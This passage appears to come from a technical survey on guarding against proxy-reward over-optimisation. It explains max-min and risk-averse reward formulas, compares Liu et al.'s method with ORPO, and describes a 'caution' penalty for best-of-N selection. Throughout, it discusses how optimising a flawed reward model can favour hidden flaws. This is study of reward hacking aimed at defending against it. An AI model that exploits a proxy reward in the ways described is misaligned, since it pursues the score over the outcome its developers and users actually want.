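Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Let m be the average proxy reward of the new policy, and let χ² = Σ B(a)(P(a)/B(a) − 1)² measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. (In tasks with many steps, P and B are the shares of time spent on each combination of state and action.) The worst case is then

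r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

The formula follows from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy and a second part uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary may choose any second part with variance 1 − r². Moving away from the reference in line with the proxy changes χ² and m² by the same amount, so the adversary cannot exploit it. Any other movement lets the adversary use the second part to lower the true reward.

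The adversary has a single variance limit across all states and actions, so randomizing can improve the worst case. If r is 0.5, choosing any one of the four investments for certain has a negative worst case, from −0.83 for cash to −1.79 for the scheme. Buying the fund 46% of the time, picking shares 35% and taking the scheme 19% guarantees 0.56. These probabilities are proportional to B(a)U(a), which makes χ² equal to m², so the second term is zero.

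Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. They tested both on five simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering game and language-model training. In the language-model task, a small language model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one supplied the true reward. The reference policy scores 0 on every measure in the table.

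| Task | Worst case, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | True reward, max-min | True reward, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −268 | −19,600 | 12.7 | 16.9 |
| Pandemic | −63 | −5.3 million | 1.25 | −1.04 |
| Glucose | −1.7 | −27.5 | 6,300 | 6,000 |
| Tomato | −1.4 | −1.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Language model | −0.10 | −1.84 | 5.4 | 8.3 |

The max-min policies had better worst cases on all five tasks, as expected from a method that optimizes the worst case, but they earned less true reward than ORPO on three of them. The worst-case figures also leave out actions that the reference policy never takes, to which the adversary could assign arbitrarily low reward.

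A bigger problem is that all the max-min worst cases are negative. Copying the reference policy would guarantee 0, so by the method's own standard the trained policies are worse than no training. They earned more true reward than the reference on every task, but the guarantee didn't ensure this. Either the training missed better solutions or the worst-case estimates are too pessimistic.

A second version of the method did achieve positive guarantees by restricting the adversary to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between vehicles, with no negative weights. The worst cases were then 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. But the guarantee depends on which features are listed. The worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, some of which the training had not included.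 In the pandemic task, for instance, the proxy left out political costs.

The designer also has to choose a value for r, usually without knowing the true one. In the traffic task, training with r = 0.3 gave a true reward of −750 on the original scale, compared with −1,004 for the reference policy. Training with r = 0.9 gave −1,337, so trusting the proxy too much produced a policy worse than the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value. They didn't compare random policies with deterministic ones, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from randomizing.

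### Penalizing each response separately

Language-model developers often train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of responses, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The usual method also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the single score with a probability distribution over the reward R that each response deserves. An adversary may change this distribution, but pays τ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old. The response is then worth

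−τ ln E[e^(−R/τ)],

where the average is over the original distribution. If that distribution is normal, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give one response 1 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give a second response 0.3. The first response has the higher average, 0.6, but with τ = 1 its value under the formula is only 0.18, compared with 0.3 for the second. A coin toss between the two is worth 0.24, the average of 0.18 and 0.3. Mixing gains nothing because the adversary changes the distribution for each response separately.

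Three existing rules for combining reward models are special cases of the formula. It gives the average score when τ is very large, the lowest score when τ is close to zero, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance when the scores are normally distributed. For other distributions, the variance rule can be inaccurate. For the first response at τ = 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, while the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ is −2.6, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues don't test the formula in training.

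Any randomness in the final policy comes from the KL penalty for leaving the original model, which acts like a second adversary with a shared budget. Taking the worst case for each response separately can also hide a reason to randomize between them. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, and another does the reverse. The lowest score for each response is then 0. But if the designer thinks that one of the models is right about both responses, the adversary has to pick a single model, and choosing between A and B with a fair coin guarantees an expected score of 1/2, as in Grand-Clément's example.

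*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also penalizes each response separately, but without retraining the language model. It modifies *best-of-N* selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Ordinary best-of-N can select a response up to N times as often as the original model would give it, so the expected hidden harm can be up to N times the original average. With N = 512, a rare flaw that the reward model scores highly can become common.

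Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score and keeps the response with the highest adjusted score. The N candidates are still drawn at random, but the method chooses among them deterministically. Because each response has a fixed penalty, there is no reason to randomize that choice.

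Yu and colleagues trained the network only on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They tested the method on that benchmark, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on mostly non-mathematical reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the share of correct answers from a three-billion-parameter language model when N is 512.

| Benchmark | Score only | Penalty only | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
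| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones it worked better without the reward model's score. The reward model was so misleading there that it was better to pick the most typical response. Part of the gain on GSM8K came from avoiding too large an N, since selection by score alone reached 79.3% at its best N, compared with 82.6% for the combined method at its best.

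One correct, concise answer ranked 976th out of 1,000 by score and first after the penalty. A long, wrong answer to another question fell from first to 996th. Yu and colleagues argue that the method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which limits how far the whole distribution can move, is too cautious because it penalizes all unusual responses alike, even good ones. Its accuracy doesn't fall as N grows, but it rarely does better than ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. A separate penalty can do better if it distinguishes bad unusual responses from good ones. But if the penalty on a bad response is too small, the system may select that response every time it appears among the candidates, with no hedge against the mistake.
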